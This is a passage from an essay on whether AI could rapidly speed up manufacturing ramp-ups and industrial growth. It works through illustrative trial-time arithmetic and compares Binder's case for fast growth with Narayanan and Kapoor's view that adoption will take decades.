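Binder thinks robots could take over physical work because they have lacked good control rather than good hardware. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job would have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could operate these machines.

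It could also be cheap. If a $30,000 robot replaced a worker costing $30 an hour and ran around the clock, it would pay for itself in

30,000 / 30 = 1,000 hours

or about six weeks. Even at a quarter of the worker's speed, it would need only about 24 weeks. The sum leaves out electricity, repairs and computing, but the purchase price is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The examples of remote control show that machines can do skilled work when a skilled person controls them. It is less clear whether AI could control them as well, and Binder's definition of AGI largely assumes that it could. He agrees that current systems are not close to AGI, and the language models in the previous section were poor at moving robot arms. His estimate therefore shows what might follow from such an AI, but not when a factory could have one.

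But many factory jobs don't need a robot with human-like hands. Binder points out that firms could mount tools directly on robot arms. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*, engineers once designed each robot for a single activity, but can now switch a robot to another job with a small change to its code.

### How long twenty trials take

Even a perfect engineer has to wait for a trial to finish. Suppose a ramp-up needs 20 trials, one after another, each with 10 days on the machine and 5 days of analysis:

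20 × (10 + 5) = 300 days

If AI cuts the analysis to half a day per trial, the ramp-up takes 210 days, which is 1.4 times faster. Even instant analysis would leave 200 days of machine time, so faster analysis alone can make the ramp-up at most 1.5 times faster. If better analysis also halves the number of trials, the ramp-up takes 105 days, which is 2.9 times faster.

A tenfold gain would mean finishing in 30 days. Ten trials with half a day of analysis each would leave 25 days for running the machine, or two and a half days per trial. So the plant would have to shorten the trials, overlap them or skip most of them.

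Suppose that eight of the ten trials fail, and that sensors let the AI recognise a failing trial after two days and stop it. The ramp-up then takes

8 × 2 + 2 × 10 + 10 × 0.5 = 41 days

If the plant also has a second machine, it can run the trials in five pairs. If the two successful trials fall in different pairs, two rounds take ten days each on the machines and the other three take two days each. With half a day of analysis after each round, the total is 28.5 days.

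| Each row adds to the one above | Days | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trials, 5 days of analysis each | 300 | 1.0 |
| Analysis takes half a day | 210 | 1.4 |
| 10 trials instead of 20 | 105 | 2.9 |
| Failing trials stop after two days | 41 | 7.3 |
| Trials run in pairs | 28.5 | 10.5 |

The figures are invented, but they show that a tenfold gain takes several improvements at once, some of which depend on the process more than on the AI.

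Calculation and simulation can replace trials when engineers already know what matters. An engineer who has calculated how far the brass shaft bends doesn't need to test it at 50 mm of overhang. But a simulation can't include a variable that its engineers don't know about, such as the colour of the circuit boards. Engineers can add a missing variable once a real trial has revealed it. Simulation therefore probably saves more trials late in a ramp-up, or on a well-understood process, than at the start of a new process.

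Running trials side by side means choosing some of them before the results of others are in. Say a machinist wants the highest speed at which a lathe runs without chatter. With one lathe, each trial can halve the range of possible speeds, so five trials narrow it to 1/32 of its original width. To get the same precision in a single round, the shop would need 31 lathes, each running at a different speed. That is five times faster but takes about six times as many trials, and it works only if all the lathes behave alike. A shop with many small lathes might manage something like this, but a battery factory with one coating line could not.

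Stopping a trial early works only if the failure gives some warning. If a tool wears out after about 300 parts, engineers may have to make most of those parts to learn how long it lasts. A sensor might detect the wear earlier, but they would first need to run some tools to failure to learn which readings precede it.

### Buildings, machines and parts

A new plant has to be built before its trials can start. Denain and Rivière estimate that construction takes six to nine months in China if money is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, assuming that people stay in charge. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months.

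Construction time limits how much faster trials can help. A Western plant that takes 24 months to build and 10 months to ramp up needs 34 months. If faster trials cut the ramp-up to one month, the total would fall to 25 months, only 1.4 times faster. With the same ramp-up times, a Chinese plant built in eight months would go from 18 months to nine, twice as fast. AI might speed up construction as well, but construction depends on permits, deliveries and building crews.

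Parts can also run short. A humanoid robot typically contains 20 to 40 precision reducers, which are gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. They think reducer makers could raise output 10 to 30 times under very strong demand, since reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

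Denain and Rivière check these figures against past emergencies. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25 times to 2.8 times. Synthetic rubber output grew 4.65 times a year, though building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. They expect robots to speed things up further once enough of them can help build factories, but they leave this out of their estimates.

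Binder does not think raw materials would stop the growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would make little difference. Electricity would hold growth back more at first, because power stations need so much equipment. He estimates that generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

A more important limitation here is that Binder's tables record what established factories buy and sell, and those factories have already finished their ramp-ups. A new plant may buy the same steel and electricity but scrap much of what it makes. He allows for construction lags, but a slow ramp-up would add to the delay.

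A simplified economy in which machines only make more machines shows how much this might matter. Its growth rate g satisfies

g = r·e^(−g·T)

where r is the growth rate if new plants reached full output at once, and T is the time between paying for a plant and getting its full output. The table sets r so that output would double every year if there were no delay.

| Delay, including construction and ramp-up | Time for output to double |
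|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year |
| 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |

Even a three-year delay leaves growth far above today's rate. Outright failure slows growth more. If half the new plants never worked and the rest took a year, output would double in 2.6 years, compared with 1.6 if they all worked. A real economy might do worse because its industries depend on each other. If new chip plants took five years to reach a good yield, robot factories that needed the chips would have to wait for them, however quickly the factories themselves could be built. Slow ramp-ups are therefore a good reason to expect output to take more than a year to double, at least at first, but a weak reason to rule out very fast growth.

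### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that factories and other organisations would adopt AI so quickly, even if it were capable enough. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its main economic effects to take decades. There is a limit to how fast people can turn new AI methods into products, decide to use them, and change how their organisations work.

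They have kept to this view. In a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they say AI often speeds up parts of the work that were not causing the delay. The 20-trial example fits this, since cutting analysis time by 90% makes the ramp-up only 1.4 times faster. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to take decades, not months or years.

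Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years without stopping it. He argues that a firm adopting AGI would be hiring skilled workers, which requires less change than switching from horses to cars. He adds that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons don't distinguish having access to a tool from using it for serious work. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

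That figure shows which models people used within one chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what a manufacturer would do if finishing a ramp-up early could save it millions. But an AI, like a skilled new engineer, would need access to the plant's records and permission to stop the line, and a firm may hesitate to give it either. Competition would push firms to grant both, as Binder expects. The pressure would be stronger in disk drives, where a product may sell for less than a year, than in medical valves, where a mistake could injure someone.

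Binder also considers what would happen if AI couldn't do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but a former forklift driver can't learn in a month to find out why a furnace produces bad steel.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the same follow-up that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. They doubt it would remove obstacles outside the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, a subject the 2025 essay barely mentioned. They still expect the pace of human and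 organisational change to matter more than progress in AI's abilities, but want to find out how institutions could remove some of the bottlenecks.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise the heads of AI companies for predicting that a century of progress will fit into a few years. As an example, they link to "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although that essay also discusses physical limits on what intelligence can do. Such limits would delay a manufacturer even if it adopted AI immediately and trusted it completely, because it would still have to wait for a ten-day trial to finish.

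### How the answer differs between products

How much time AI could save depends on what a plant already has.

| Case | Already available | Likely to take longest |
|---|---|---|
| A machined part in an existing workshop | Machines, skilled staff, suppliers | Waiting for material and machine time |
| A known product in a new plant | A working process elsewhere | Construction and adapting to the site |
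| A new chip or battery process | General science, experience with similar processes | Trials |
| A plant in an economy with few experienced workers | Documents, perhaps machines | Training and finding suppliers |

AI can help soonest with machined parts, because machinists can correct its mistakes. At MSP Manufacturing, a part that once took 90 minutes to program took 22 with CloudNC's software, including the operator's corrections. Saving 68 minutes hardly matters on an order that takes two weeks to deliver, but the gain could be much larger if orders are waiting for a programmer. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, one person can program five parts at 90 minutes each, or 30 if each needs only 15 minutes of attention, though the machines may not be able to produce parts that quickly.

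MSP's figures cover only the programming, so they don't show how long the workshop took to make the first good part. A proper test of AI's effect on ramp-up would compare how long similar products take to get from first output to planned yield with and without it. Ideally, researchers would choose at random which launches use AI, because managers might otherwise pick the easy ones.

**A known product in a new plant.** An AI with access to both sites could answer questions from the old plant's records and look for differences between the two lines, which Intel's engineers did by hand. That could reduce the cost of transfer, but the new site would still not be identical to the old one. The National Academies' *Marshaling Technology for Development* argues that setting up production at a new site is always partly an innovation, even when other factories already make the product, because the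 surroundings are new. AI may also save little time when a transfer already goes well. TSMC reported yields in Arizona comparable to those in Taiwan within months of starting production, after years of construction. AI would be more useful there for reducing the number of experts who had to move than for shortening the ramp-up.

No records show how to make a new chip or battery process work, so the development time depends mostly on the number and length of the trials. If a test batch takes eight weeks to pass through a production line, five batches in sequence take 40 weeks, however quickly an AI reads the results. Starting a new batch every week produces data faster, but engineers must choose the first eight before they have seen a finished one. An AI could still save months by choosing better batches, and a small improvement in those choices might save more time than much faster analysis.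 Such an AI might also have helped Northvolt find the causes of its scrap before the company ran out of money, if the factory was recording the right measurements.

AI could matter most in an economy with few experienced workers, where good teachers are scarce and cost a lot to bring in. Much of the Soviet training that helped Chinese steel plants was in subjects AI models already handle well, such as statistics and quality control. Among customer support agents, novices gained most from AI advice. But the information East Germany stole helped most in sectors that were already close to West German productivity, and novices in the biology trial gained no clear benefit from AI models.

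The difference may be whether people can tell when advice is wrong. The support agents were already doing the job and could see how customers responded, while someone starting up an unfamiliar furnace may not know for weeks that the AI has misdiagnosed the problem. An AI teacher would therefore be most useful where staff can check its advice quickly and cheaply, such as by measuring a part or sampling molten iron. It could also teach local suppliers, but a supplier that had never made a precision forging would need machines and trials before the main plant could rely on its forgings.
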